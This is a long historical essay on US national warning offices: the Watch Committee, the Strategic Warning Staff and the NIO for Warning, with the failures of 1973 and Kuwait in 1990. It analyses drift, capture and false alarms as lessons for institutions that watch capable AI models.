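# Lessons from Dedicated National Warning Offices for Institutions Watching AI

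## What a warning office does and how it can fail

A warning office's main duty is to detect a developing danger and tell decision-makers in time for them to act. Governments have set up such offices to watch foreign armies, coal mines, banking systems and, since 2023, the most capable AI models. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, traces the American view that warning is a distinct kind of intelligence work to the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. He adds that practitioners wrote more of the literature on warning than academics did, which is why so much of the vocabulary is military.

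Specialists divide warnings by how much time they leave. Cynthia Grabo, a US Defense Department warning analyst for thirty years, explained the division in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, or is so close that the forces can't be called back. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures and perhaps prevent the attack. *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), by John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, says strategic warning looks six months to two years ahead. Warning offices exist mainly to provide strategic warning.

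A regulator also watches for danger, but it writes rules and punishes people who break them. A warning office usually cannot compel anyone, and a danger may grow for years without anyone breaking a rule. Staff at research institutes choose their own questions, publish for anyone interested, and can wait until the evidence is good. A warning analyst has to reach a conclusion long before the evidence is complete, and Grabo thought rigorous academic training could make this harder.

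The institution most similar to a warning office is the general intelligence service, where most analysts report current events and estimate the likeliest outcome. Warning specialists study possible outcomes that would be very bad. Real organisations do both, so whether one counts as a warning office depends on which duty comes first. *Australia needs a national centre for strategic warning intelligence*, from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, proposes an office devoted almost entirely to warning. It would have a deliberately small staff on loan from several agencies, and its leaders would be independent of those agencies' interests and have access to decision-makers.

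### The warning chain

A warning helps only if someone detects the signs, interprets them, tells a person with the power to respond, and persuades that person, who must then act. In a 2017 paper that Proctor summarises, CIA analysts described a "fragile chain of warning", in which a break at any step can defeat the whole effort. People who plan for floods and storms reached much the same view. *Early warning system*, the definition used by UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office, lists four components, and failure in one can bring down the entire system.

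Detection relies on indicators, which are observable events that analysts choose in advance because they should appear before the danger does. A typical one is an army requisitioning civilian trucks. According to Proctor, writers on the subject largely agree that a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique to the danger in question. Grabo argues that detection failed at Pearl Harbor because the Americans misjudged the threat and so did not fully use reconnaissance assets they already had, which could have searched for the Japanese task force.

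Interpretation can fail even when the signs are public. India's new government had promised during its 1998 election campaign to resume nuclear tests, and in May it did. US analysts did not expect it to move so quickly. Davis (2002), a CIA veteran writing for the agency's school of analysis, reports that the official review, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, pointed to mirror-imaging. This is the habit of assuming that a foreign government weighs risks as an American one would.

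Grabo insisted that a leader must be warned and must also know that he has been warned. A sentence at the end of a long routine report does not achieve this, and Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, says such sentences are usually insurance against later blame. Timing matters as much as clarity. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former US warning officer, as saying that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment."

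Warnings most often fail at the persuasion stage, according to *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence Culture* by Gilmour, who once worked in Canada's national security community. Henry Kissinger reputedly said, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." In October 1990 US intelligence correctly warned that Yugoslavia was close to collapse, but senior officials ignored the warning because it was unwelcome, as Manosevitz recounts from Gentry and Gordon's history in *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*

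A reader who believes a warning may still do too little. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* says the warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine "were correct and early. The response was neither." But holding back is sometimes a reasoned choice. Grabo points out that mobilising an army is very expensive and may either deter an attack or provoke one.

Sources differ on how much of this chain an office should answer for. Most writers on warning count a warning as a success only if it leads to action. The US Defense Department's warning handbook requires only that the warning enable a decision, which may be a decision to do nothing. Proctor points out that requiring action conflicts with the expectation that Western intelligence officers stay out of policy, because an officer who must get a leader to act is in effect arguing for a policy.

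After a disaster, the public rarely sees which step failed, so it seems that nobody gave warning. In 2020 *Foreign Policy* published an article by the political scientist Micah Zenko titled "The Coronavirus Is the Worst Intelligence Failure in U.S. History". Anonymous All-Sourcer (2020), in *The Coronavirus Pandemic is a Failure in Leadership*, agreed with nearly all of the article except its title, because the failings Zenko described were those of political leaders. Responsible Statecraft (2020) predicted that the intelligence agencies would get no credit in later scorecards for their warnings about the virus.

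A fair judgment of a warning office therefore needs dated records of what the office said, to whom, and what the recipient did next. It may also be better to ask whether the country was at the right level of readiness, as a 1996 working group on intelligence reform, quoted by Davis, proposed. A government can be surprised by an attack and still be well prepared for it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) offers a typology for judging warnings instead of simply calling them successes or failures.

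### Six ways of organising the work

According to Proctor, Gentry and Gordon identify six ways that governments have organised warning. National leaders can do the warning themselves. A government can make it part of every analyst's job, an approach that intelligence professionals still disagree about. It can create a separate warning organisation, or a hybrid in which a few specialists work alongside ordinary analysts who also keep watch. In a whole-of-government system, departments outside intelligence share the task. Finally, a government can have no warning organisation, which in practice means having no effective intelligence system. Manosevitz counts only five models in the same book, perhaps because he leaves out the last.

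Each arrangement has a different weak point. A leader who does the warning himself doesn't need to persuade anyone, but he has nobody to contradict him. In 1941, for example, Stalin saw reports that Germany was preparing to invade the Soviet Union and discounted them. This is one of the failures that Gentry and Gordon examine.

A separate office is free of the daily demand for news, and Proctor thinks its staff are more likely to keep improbable dangers in view. But it has to compete for readers' attention. Hybrid arrangements lead to disputes over jurisdiction, and Proctor doubts that they will often get the authority over other analysts and the access to leaders that they need. Gentry and Gordon want a small unit of senior analysts who can bypass the usual process of getting agencies to agree. Manosevitz objects that they never address the unit's risks, including groupthink and the selective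 use of evidence.

In their book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy propose putting a small team inside the US president's office, with an intentionally vague mandate to look across all departments for emerging threats. This would bring the people who write warnings closer to those who read them. Proctor expects the team would still face most of the difficulties that intelligence offices face.

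### Drift, capture, abolition and loss of capacity

An office can also lose its hold on the chain altogether, and it can do so without closing.

Drift means that an office keeps its name while its daily work moves away from warning, for example into routine reporting. It happens because officials ask for other things. Gilmour recalls that in his time officials at the centre of the Canadian government asked what was happening or had just happened, and rarely if ever what could happen. He also notes that when a threat spotted by a warning desk becomes a live issue, the desk slowly turns into an ordinary one unless it hands the issue over to ordinary analysts. To show drift, one would compare, over several years, how many of an office's papers concern dangers that are not yet in the news and how many go to a named official with a decision to make. A rising number of publications is poor evidence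 that an office is still focused on warning, because routine reporting also produces many publications.

Capture means that an office comes to serve the interests of those it watches, through dependence, shared outlook or pressure. Cold War intelligence offers few clean examples, since the Soviet general staff had little influence over American analysts. Inspectors and financial supervisors are much closer to the people they watch, who may supply their data and perhaps their next job. Pressure can also come from an office's own superiors. RSIS (2006), a Singapore school of international affairs, warned that bureaucracies discourage frank assessments when they punish people for delivering unwelcome ones, and that constantly rotating analysts encourages short-term, risk-averse habits.

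Good evidence that a warning office has been captured by the party it watches would be a gap between what its staff knew and what it told its readers, or drafts that managers softened after that party complained. Agreement between the office and the watched party is weak evidence of capture, because the watched party is sometimes right.

Abolition, the ending of an office by law or by order, is the easiest of the four to establish because it leaves a dated document. It is harder to find out what happened to the duty to warn. If another body inherited the staff, the files and the access to leaders, little may have changed. If the order only spread the duty across a large organisation, the useful check is whether a named person would have to answer for a missed warning. Abolition may not be final. A 2018 RAND study that Proctor cites found that US intelligence has set up warning roles, discarded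 them and sometimes set them up again.

An office loses capacity when it still exists in law but no longer has the staff, money or permission it needs to warn. The evidence is in headcounts, budgets, vacant director's posts, lapsed data agreements and rules about who must approve a publication. Hybrid CoE (2020), a European centre that studies covert and irregular threats, observed that intelligence organisations publicly call strategic warning vital, while in practice many treat it as a box to tick and let most resources go to the hot topics of the day. An office that has lost capacity is likely to drift as well, because the scheduled report is the easiest thing for its few remaining staff to keep up.

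### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose none of this happens and the office is good at its job. Suppose also that a danger arises in 2% of months, and that the office catches 90% of these dangers but raises a false alarm, a warning of something that does not then happen, in 10% of quiet months. Over ten years, or 120 months, the averages would be as follows.

| | Office raises an alarm | Office stays silent | Total months |
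|---|---|---|---|
| Danger arises | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| No danger | 11.8 | 105.8 | 117.6 |
| Total | 13.9 | 106.1 | 120 |

The office catches about two dangers and raises about twelve false alarms. Only 15.5% of its alarms are true because quiet months outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate in the quiet months produces far more false alarms than true ones.

To the office, this is an excellent record. An alarm raises the chance of danger nearly eightfold, from 2% to 15.5%, and silence lowers it to about 0.2%. But more than five in six alarms are false, so the office looks unreliable to the officials who receive them. Their limited time in post makes this impression worse. If the months are independent, an official who serves four years should expect between four and five false alarms and has a 42% chance of never seeing a true one.

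It can still be right to act on such alarms. If the chance of harm is 15.5%, a response that would fully prevent it is worthwhile on average when the harm would cost more than about six and a half times as much as the response. Grabo made the same point about Pearl Harbor. She thought commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet given even a 10% probability of attack. But the official has to fund all fourteen responses, and each one, as Davis notes, may draw money and attention away from another threat that turns out to be real.

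Success can even count against the office. If leaders respond well to both true alarms and the dangers recede, the office has a record of fourteen alarms and no disasters. Grabo observed that a non-event attracts no attention and that a nation can rarely prove a forecast saved it. Davis adds that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics counted the strategic warnings that worked.

Writers on warning disagree about how much false alarms matter. Keith Clark, in a 1965 article that Proctor quotes, held that people forgive a false alarm much more easily than a miss. Others reply that repeated false alarms dull people's reactions. Clark is probably right about any single alarm, but here the people being warned have to forgive a dozen. In the winter of 1939–40 Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The warnings that reached the Dutch were valid when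 given, but each postponement made them look false. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

Better detection hardly helps, since only 17% of the office's alarms would be true even if it caught every danger. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% instead would raise the figure to 27%. For half the alarms to be true, the office could raise false alarms in no more than about 1.8% of quiet months. Graded warnings ease the problem somewhat, because a reader can respond to a low grade with a small precaution. The US Defense Department uses four grades, ranging from conditions that could produce a crisis to an imminent crisis. But Proctor notes that officials may think nobody is watching a threat if they hear about it only when it crosses a threshold, and that they stop listening if they hear of every small shift.

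The office can also issue fewer warnings. Suppose it demands stronger evidence, and so raises a false alarm in only 1% of quiet months but catches only half the dangers. Over ten years it would raise two or three alarms, about half of them true, and its readers would have good reason to trust it. But it would miss more than one danger on average, compared with about a quarter of one for the noisier office.

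## The Watch Committee and the National Indications Center, 1950–1975

The first American warning body came to resemble the quieter of these two imaginary offices. For 25 years, a committee from the main intelligence agencies met every week to assess whether the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack. It seldom raised an alarm, and it failed to warn of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973.

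### From a checklist to a committee

The Watch Committee grew out of a checklist that British analysts gave their American colleagues in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. It listed signs that might reveal Soviet intentions in Germany. According to Timothy Sayle's *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (2025), the Americans then drew up a much longer list of 112 indicators, which the British cut to 81. Early in 1949 the State Department proposed an interagency "watch committee" to follow such signs, but the CIA resisted because it regarded the task as its own. Late that year the agencies settled for a looser arrangement in which each would name two "Check List officers" to follow the evidence on the indicators and meet informally.

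In January 1950 the Army argued that this was not enough. State Department officials agreed because they wanted a body whose members would compare the evidence and judge it together. The agencies were still negotiating a charter when North Korea invaded the South in June. According to Grabo, who wrote for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, the attack caught them largely by surprise. Within weeks an interagency committee was meeting regularly. That autumn the agencies merged it with an Army group to form the Watch Committee, which they made formally responsible for alerting the government.

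The Korean failure may not have been one of detection. Euan Davis points out in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that analysts had warned about North Korea repeatedly in the year before the invasion, and that earlier troop movements of the same kind had always turned out to be preparations for manoeuvres. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, which a veteran warning analyst wrote in the early 1970s, opens with a colleague's claim that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and China's later intervention. If so, the warnings failed because nobody believed them, and a better checklist would not have helped.

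The committee got a permanent staff in 1954. A review team led by the CIA's Huntington Sheldon had visited the air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, where officers plugged each piece of evidence into a wall board whose colours changed from yellow to red to black. The team recommended a worldwide indications centre on this model, although Sheldon himself did not think the board was a satisfactory method. G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, saw the problem when he visited. Evidence could turn the whole board black and war might still not come, because the board could not show what Soviet leaders intended.

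The National Indications Center opened with a staff of about twenty. The National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, agreed to give the committee all significant information, including what American forces and diplomats were doing abroad. Without knowing about American moves, analysts might mistake a Soviet reaction for preparation to attack. But an Army memorandum, *The Watch Committee*, noted that other agencies still kept some closely held messages from the center and that its staff was barely large enough.

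### The weekly cycle

By the late 1950s the center had a staff of 25, mostly at the rank of colonel or naval captain. Thomas Patton described their weekly routine from the inside in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*. On Monday they reviewed the weekend's information and sent the agencies a draft agenda. Each agency held its own preparatory meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee, made up of generals and senior colonels under the CIA's deputy director, went through the evidence for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions in the meeting. Members then cleared the wording with the heads of their agencies, who sat on the United States Intelligence Board. Analysts across the agencies commented on the rest of the text on Thursday, and the printed Watch Report went out on Friday.

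He admitted that this was ponderous, but the habit of arguing together helped the committee in emergencies. It had sometimes sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after its members were called to meet.

The staff worked from lists of indicators, the major steps that the Soviets had to take before they were ready to fight, and called evidence of such a step an indication. Patton and his colleagues sorted the indicators into four stages. Long-range indicators, such as a drive to build up a particular military capability, did not commit the Soviets to war. Medium-range ones might follow a decision to ready the country for any eventuality. Short-range ones included moving forces into position for a specific attack, and the last group covered actions immediately before the attack. Actions in later stages were more urgent and costly, so they were stronger signs that leaders had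 decided.

Some indicators were everyday things. Embassy staff in Moscow might notice that subway stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual places, both possible signs of civil-defence preparations. Euan Davis suggested watching for art treasures being crated and moved out of a capital. The warning staff kept card files and long charts on rolls of shelf paper, and dropped some of these methods because they took too much time.

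Patton acknowledged that the lists went out of date quickly and that his colleagues had found nothing satisfactory for missiles, the weapon that did most to shorten warning time. The lists were also weak in local confrontations, where an army may already be fully in place and the only thing left to detect is a political decision to use it.

### How the report became routine

The first source of drift was the schedule, which required the committee to publish every Friday whether or not it had anything to warn about. In October 1974 William Colby, who as director of central intelligence ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, told the White House in *Intelligence Warning* (1974) that the weekly reports were "essentially negative" and of little if any value to policymakers, and that the committee had had little occasion to issue warnings in twenty years.

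Colby was arguing for a replacement, and this last point is partly unfair. The committee's main subject was a Communist attack on the United States or its allies, and such attacks were rare. A report that no attack is coming can be useful if readers believe the committee would warn them if it expected one. But the issue of 4 October 1973 was number 1,206, and after so many reassurances, few officials can have read it as closely as the first.

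The agencies also negotiated the report's wording. Patton thought that joint drafting protected the committee from raising false alarms, and it probably did. But a December 1972 CIA background paper called the report's blandness one of its greatest weaknesses, and attributed it to the need for "compromise language to paper over major differences between agency 'positions'" (quoted in James Marchio, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, 2026). Requiring everyone to agree has much the same effect as demanding stronger evidence, but it is a poor substitute, because agencies that share a mistaken assumption will agree easily.

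During the 1960s the committee expanded its coverage to events in Laos, South Vietnam, Thailand, Cuba, the Middle East and the border between China and India, reasoning that Communist powers might exploit trouble there. Colby complained in October 1974 that the committee's charter was too narrow to cover most of what policymakers needed to hear about, and in December that its focus on small problems kept it from the major ones. Both complaints could be true if the committee had added places to its weekly survey without gaining a clearer duty to warn about them.

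Critics had pointed to these faults for years. In 1972 a study for the Pentagon's intelligence chief called for a drastic restructuring, and the CIA did not reply until 1974, with a critical study of its own. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) says that the committee and its staff "had never really changed its way of doing business." One reason was that some critics wanted to narrow the committee's charter while others wanted to extend it. Another was that any change needed the consent of the agencies that negotiated the report each week.

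### What the committee said in 1968 and 1973

Several weeks before Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968, the warning staff and committee reported that the Soviets were militarily ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary. Euan Davis cited this as a satisfactory example of strategic warning. The report was early and correct, but it left open whether the Soviets would intervene, at a time when many in the intelligence agencies were arguing that fear of world opinion would hold them back.

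The committee did much worse five years later. In early October 1973 Syria was massing troops near the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Egypt was holding a large exercise. On 4 October the United States Intelligence Board's *Combined Watch Report* (1973) stated that major Arab-Israeli hostilities remained "unlikely for the immediate future", although the risk of localised fighting had risen slightly. Two days later Egypt and Syria attacked. Within a day, according to the US research organisation CNA (2013), Arab armies had seized the east bank of the Suez Canal.

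The committee met in special session at nine in the morning, Washington time, on 6 October, after the fighting had begun. The Watch Committee (1973) still found "no hard evidence" of a major, coordinated offensive. Its members thought that each side had been reacting to perceived threats from the other, and that at most the Arabs, probably the Syrians, had been planning a raid. They knew that the Soviets had hurriedly withdrawn some of their people, probably families, and took this to mean that Moscow was alarmed by the rising tension. The withdrawal was at least as consistent with the Soviets knowing about an attack in advance. Under Patton's doctrine, a warning analyst should have considered that explanation first.

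A review by several agencies that December concluded that analysts' judgements before the war had been "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong" (quoted in Matthew Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). Historians at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote that the 4 October conclusion would "haunt the intelligence community like no other since Pearl Harbor" (extracted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*).

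The CIA and the Israelis also doubted that war was coming, and the CIA was sceptical of an NSA intern's conclusions when she briefed it on 4 October. That others made the same mistake does little to excuse the committee, because a warning body that reports only what the agencies already agree on cannot correct them when they are all wrong.

Colby later concluded more generally that leaders often decide to use force only at the last moment, as he believed the Soviets had in 1968, so analysts who wait for hard evidence of a decision will warn too late. He wanted a formal warning as soon as an adversary began to seriously consider force. By that standard, the 1968 report was better than it seems, and the committee applied the wrong test when it searched for hard evidence on 6 October 1973.

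### The reorganisation of March 1975

The 1973 failure alone did not close the committee. In August 1974, three months after India surprised the agencies with a nuclear test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained that after every crisis he learned of intelligence that had never reached him or the president. An interagency group spent that autumn designing a replacement and arguing over who would control it. General Daniel Graham, the new head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wanted his agency to run strategic warning on behalf of the director of central intelligence, but the State Department and the NSA resisted.

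The CIA's 1974 study had recommended a shorter list of priorities, focused on direct threats from the Soviet Union and China. It also recommended moving the staff closer to the analysts and communications they depended on, and creating a group to oversee their work. The agencies adopted most of this, and a Strategic Warning Staff took over on 3 March 1975. The DIA's *Establishment of Strategic Warning Staff* announced that the committee and center were to be "disestablished" and that the new staff would work beside the military's intelligence center at the Pentagon. The staff had posts for ten analysts, two each from the CIA, the DIA and the NSA and one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department. General Lincoln Faurer of the DIA led it as special assistant to Colby, and a CIA officer ran it day to day.

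The new staff's remit covered military action abroad by the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies, China or North Korea, and other uses of their forces that might bring a confrontation with the United States. William Hyland of the State Department objected that the draft definition was too fuzzy, and that policymakers would care greatly about a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, which was not an ally. Colby himself had pointed out that if tension in the Middle East ended in a Syrian attack on Israel, the staff would have no responsibility for warning of it. Its main duty therefore did not cover the kind of war that had done most to discredit the old committee.

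Colby responded by adding a second channel, the Alert Memorandum, a short paper whose sole purpose was to tell senior officials that they were being warned. Any agency could propose one, and the National Intelligence Officers, senior analysts who each covered a region or subject, would write it. The agencies issued fifteen in the first year. Colby recalled in his memoirs that they included some cries of "Wolf" and many solid warnings, some of which had prompted officials to head off the events they warned of.

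The rules for the new staff were meant to correct the old report's faults. Faurer's team chose a monthly report because a weekly would be too close to the Watch Report and might have the same problems, according to the note of a planning meeting in the CIA's *Strategic Warning Staff* (1975). The staff would ask the agencies for contributions but could publish its own interpretation, noting any major disagreement. Reports would go to Colby first, then to the agency heads. In an emergency, Faurer could send a warning straight to the president. The CIA's planners expected these rules to keep the staff from taking the "least common denominator" approach.

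### What became of the staff

The new staff soon faced some of the old pressures. Its first monthly report strayed into lesser crises, though Colby's deputies thought the second was much better. Some agencies also pressed the staff for daily notes like those the center had written, but Colby's advisers urged him to discourage any daily product. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, read the monthly report closely, but nobody had systematically surveyed its readers.

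The agencies offered advice more readily than they assigned people. In October 1975 the staff still had no analysts from the State Department, the Army or the Navy, which left three of its ten posts empty. Its supporters, including Colby, then left, while congressional investigations into the intelligence agencies took up attention. No Alert Memorandum appeared between August 1976 and late 1978.

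In June 1976 a senior CIA research manager argued that the staff was not equipped to give strategic warning, that this duty belonged to all the agencies, and that the staff should lose it. The staff's former director and two CIA colleagues replied that it existed to take a second look at the indicators without having to produce daily news, and that fifteen months was too short a trial. They asked the agencies to fill the posts. The staff survived, but by 1981 officials were circulating a paper with six options for its future, including elimination. In October 1982 they disbanded it and set up a National Warning Staff to support the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post created in 1979 to give the whole function a single head.

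## The National Intelligence Officer for Warning: creation, Kuwait 1990 and the 1992 review

In August 1978 the staff of the House intelligence committee finished a study of how well the intelligence agencies warned the government. They urged Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, to put someone in charge of warning. Officials had discussed such a post in 1974, according to *National Intelligence Warning*, an article in NSA's in-house journal. Turner created the post in October 1978 and gave it to Richard Lehman, a senior intelligence officer who had worked on warning before. Some people date the post to 1979 because the directive that set its duties took effect on 23 May of that year.

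The CIA explained in a January 1981 memorandum that officials had wanted one person to be responsible for warning at the national level. They had also realized that most "intelligence warning failures" involved neither an attack on American forces nor the use of force by the Soviet Union, China or North Korea. The Strategic Warning Staff concentrated on those three countries, while the NIO for Warning was to help the government avoid surprise anywhere.

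### What the officer could do alone

The officer worked in the National Foreign Assessment Center, then the CIA's analytical branch. Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, set out the duties in the directive *National Intelligence Warning* (1979). The officer was to look for rival interpretations among the agencies, supervise the Strategic Warning Staff and chair a working group of senior officials, relying on existing organisations as far as possible. Either the officer or the deputy had to come from the Defense Department.

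Normally the officer could only recommend that the director or his deputy send a warning. If time was short, the officer could send one straight to the president and the National Security Council, copying the director at the same time. For slower dangers the post depended on the regional NIOs, who reviewed their own areas every month. Under the plan in CIA's *Indications and Warning* (1978), the officer would direct them on what to warn about, when and how. The regional NIOs would tell the director what deserved attention over the next one to three months.

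Lehman revived the Alert Memorandum, and the first new one went out on 29 November 1978. The manager who wrote the NSA article thought many of the new memoranda were remarkably accurate and added that agencies rarely dissented from them. The agencies may have agreed, or they may have negotiated away their differences, as they had in the old Watch Report.

The officer had hardly any staff. In 1979 Turner approved moving several people from the Strategic Warning Staff into the officer's own office, but the move never happened, and in January 1981 the office still consisted of two people. The larger Strategic Warning Staff remained at the Pentagon, and the officer dealt with it by telephone and shuttle bus. That staff helped with the Soviet Union and China but did little or nothing on the rest of the world, which was the subject of 24 of the 31 Alert Memoranda issued since the post began.

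### Kuwait, July 1990

Charles Allen, who had joined the CIA in 1958, was NIO for Warning when Iraq massed its army on Kuwait's border. The Defense Intelligence Agency's day-by-day chronology is the fullest record of what American analysts saw. The agency compiled it to draw lessons for itself, so the chronology is better evidence of what the agency knew and sent than of how well it performed.

In November 1989 the DIA judged that Iraq was unlikely to attack any Arab neighbour, except possibly Syria, within three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know* reports that Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, acknowledged to a House committee that the agency had given President George H. W. Bush a similar forecast. Military planners at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, took the danger more seriously. They had adopted an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as the scenario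 for a large exercise, which they held from 20 to 28 July 1990, while the real invasion force was gathering.

On 17 July Saddam Hussein publicly condemned Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates over their oil policies, and the first unconfirmed reports of troops in southern Iraq arrived. Two days later the DIA learned that two divisions were moving towards the border. By 21 July parts of two more armoured divisions had arrived, but without supply units. On 22 July analysts counted 305 modern tanks in assembly areas north of Kuwait, and the next day they saw Iraq setting up a supply site. By 27 July a supply train for the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, was heading south. Iraq switched on its air-defence radars on 29 July, according to a US Air Force chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive. On 1 August its artillery moved forward.

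Analysts largely agreed about what was on the border but disagreed about its purpose. Most of the judgements below come from the DIA's chronology, and one comes from the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990), a summary for senior officials. Richard Russell described Allen's "warning of war" memorandum in a 2002 journal article that SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen* reproduces in part.

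| Date | Who made the judgement | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | DIA daily digest | Significant force unlikely; small incursions possible |
| 25 July | DIA special assessment | Force unlikely, although Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days |
| 25 July | CIA daily | Iraq probably not bluffing; first move likely to be a limited operation |
| 25 July | Charles Allen | Better than 60% chance of some military operation; Iraq nearly able to occupy much of Kuwait |
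| 27 July | DIA daily digest | Tension easing; Kuwait would give Iraq most of what it wanted |
| 27 July | DIA's senior Middle East officer | Iraq would invade |
| 30 July | DIA daily digest | Some military action likely if Kuwait stood firm |
| 1 August | DIA and Central Command | Invasion imminent |

On 27 July the DIA's published digest reported that the crisis was easing, while its senior Middle East officer, Pat Lang, and his colleagues were telling Kuwait's ambassador at the Pentagon that Iraq was going to invade. Lang had already written to the DIA's director on 19 July that the Iraqi activity was "not a rehearsal", and the message had gone on to Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

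Foreign governments were mostly reassuring. By 25 July Kuwait had begun to relax its military alert, which the CIA thought was probably a mistake. The American ambassador, April Glaspie, later testified that Saddam told her "in very clear terms" that day that he would not invade. During the meeting he telephoned Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, and made the same promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*. Mitzel's *When Will We Listen?* (1997), a study for the US Air War College, quotes the memoirs of James Baker, then secretary of state. Baker recalled that Mubarak and King Hussein of Jordan were still calling Saddam's threats bluster on 31 July. Israeli intelligence had thought the threats were meant to deter an Israeli attack. Most American allies, Baker added, worried more that the United States would overreact.

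Officials responded, but they sent Iraq mixed signals. On 24 July American tanker aircraft flew to the Emirates for an exercise meant to show concern. That day the State Department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, told reporters that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait. Assistant Secretary John Kelly told a House committee much the same thing two days before the invasion, according to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991). ADST, an American diplomatic history association, records that Glaspie had no specific instructions for her meeting. She testified that she had firmly warned Saddam that the United States was prepared to intervene. Hill (2000) reports that the State Department also summoned Iraq's ambassador and sternly cautioned him. On 31 July the head of Central Command briefed the defence secretary on options for deploying forces. Iraq invaded early on 2 August.

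### Was the warning ignored, late or outnumbered?

Allen told Mitzel in 1996 that he could not persuade Bush's national security team to stop relying on Arab leaders, who assured them that Saddam was bluffing. His account is the best evidence that officials ignored the warning, but it also shows that they heard it. They gave more weight to people who knew Saddam personally than to an officer working mainly from images of Iraqi preparations.

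Some officials had military reasons to doubt that Iraq would invade. According to Bob Woodward's *The Commanders* (1991), Lang wrote three days before the invasion that Iraq's force was too large for a bluff, but Powell regarded this as a personal assessment with no new information behind it. Iraq still lacked the communications, munitions and air power that Powell expected to see before a ground attack. These were sensible indicators for a difficult war, but Iraq needed much less to overrun Kuwait, which it did within hours.

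Allen's memorandum came eight days before the invasion. That made it strategic warning under Turner's directive, which counted any notice before the fighting started, but it fell far short of Gentry and Gordon's minimum of six months. In 1961 Britain had moved troops into Kuwait before Iraq could carry out an earlier threat. In 1990 a large American force would have needed Saudi Arabia's permission, which King Fahd gave only on 6 August, after Kuwait had fallen. But the president could have threatened Saddam publicly within hours.

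It is uncertain whether a threat would have stopped the invasion. The CIA thought Saddam almost certainly feared that a broad attack would bring in the United States. But Chardell (2023) traces the Iraqi leadership's private debate about the end of the Cold War to late 1989. In a February 1990 speech, Saddam warned other Arab leaders that the Gulf could fall under American control, so he might have taken a threat as proof that he was right.

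Mitzel argues that analysts could have warned much earlier, because Iraqi speeches and press reports alone should have led them to treat invasion as nearly certain by 17 July. This argument relies too much on hindsight. The CIA's daily of 25 July noted that Iraq had threatened Kuwait in 1961 and 1973 and backed down both times. Saddam's fiercest threats that spring were against Israel, which he did not attack that summer. Allen said the speeches had not been a defining element in his own judgement.

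The better explanation for the weak response is that Allen was one voice among many, and his warning was easy to reconcile with milder ones. His odds were for "a military operation of some sort", so an official could have accepted them in full and still agreed with the CIA that the first move would be limited, expecting Iraq to seize an oil field or two disputed islands. Allen himself thought the evidence pointed to something larger, and told Mitzel that the build-up was "much more than was necessary for a limited seizure" of the oil field. If he had given separate odds for a raid and for the conquest of the whole country, the president's advisers would have had a clearer choice.

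If harm is 60% likely, it need only be about 1.7 times as bad as the drawbacks of a preventive response to justify acting. A blunt message to Baghdad, private or public, would have passed this test even if the danger had been only a raid, unless officials thought it would provoke Saddam.

Allen's personal standing may also have mattered. In 1973 he told President Nixon in the daily intelligence brief that the Egyptian and Syrian military exercises were a bluff. William Webster, the director he advised in 1990, had formally reprimanded him during the CIA's internal inquiry into the Iran-Contra arms scandal, although Allen later got the reprimand lifted. Colleagues described him as brilliant and difficult. These accounts don't show that officials discounted the Kuwait warning for these reasons, but a post with almost no staff depended heavily on its holder's reputation.

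Later accounts have simplified the story in opposite directions. Bernard Trainor, a retired general who co-wrote a history of the war, told PBS that the intelligence people became convinced Iraq would invade while the administration saw only sabre-rattling. But the DIA was publishing reassuring judgements days before the attack. Al-Monitor wrote in a 2015 anniversary article that the crisis had arrived "with little or no warning", although Allen had warned the recipients of his memorandum.

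### The 1992 task force

Gates became director of central intelligence (DCI) in November 1991 and asked a small task force whether the warning system still made sense. He thought it probably needed fundamental change. Its old priority, a Soviet-led attack that insiders called "big W", was giving way to instability around the world, or "little w". Gordon Negus chaired the DCI Task Force, which heard 47 expert witnesses and delivered *Improving Intelligence Warning* on 29 May 1992.

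The members concluded that warning was the most important service the intelligence agencies could provide, and that the agencies had never given it first priority. They wrote that all the "bureaucratic solutions previously attempted have not worked for the long haul". They also could not find a major warning failure in fifty years that had come from a simple lack of information. In each case the agencies had failed to draw a clear warning from the information they had, a description that fits Kuwait well.

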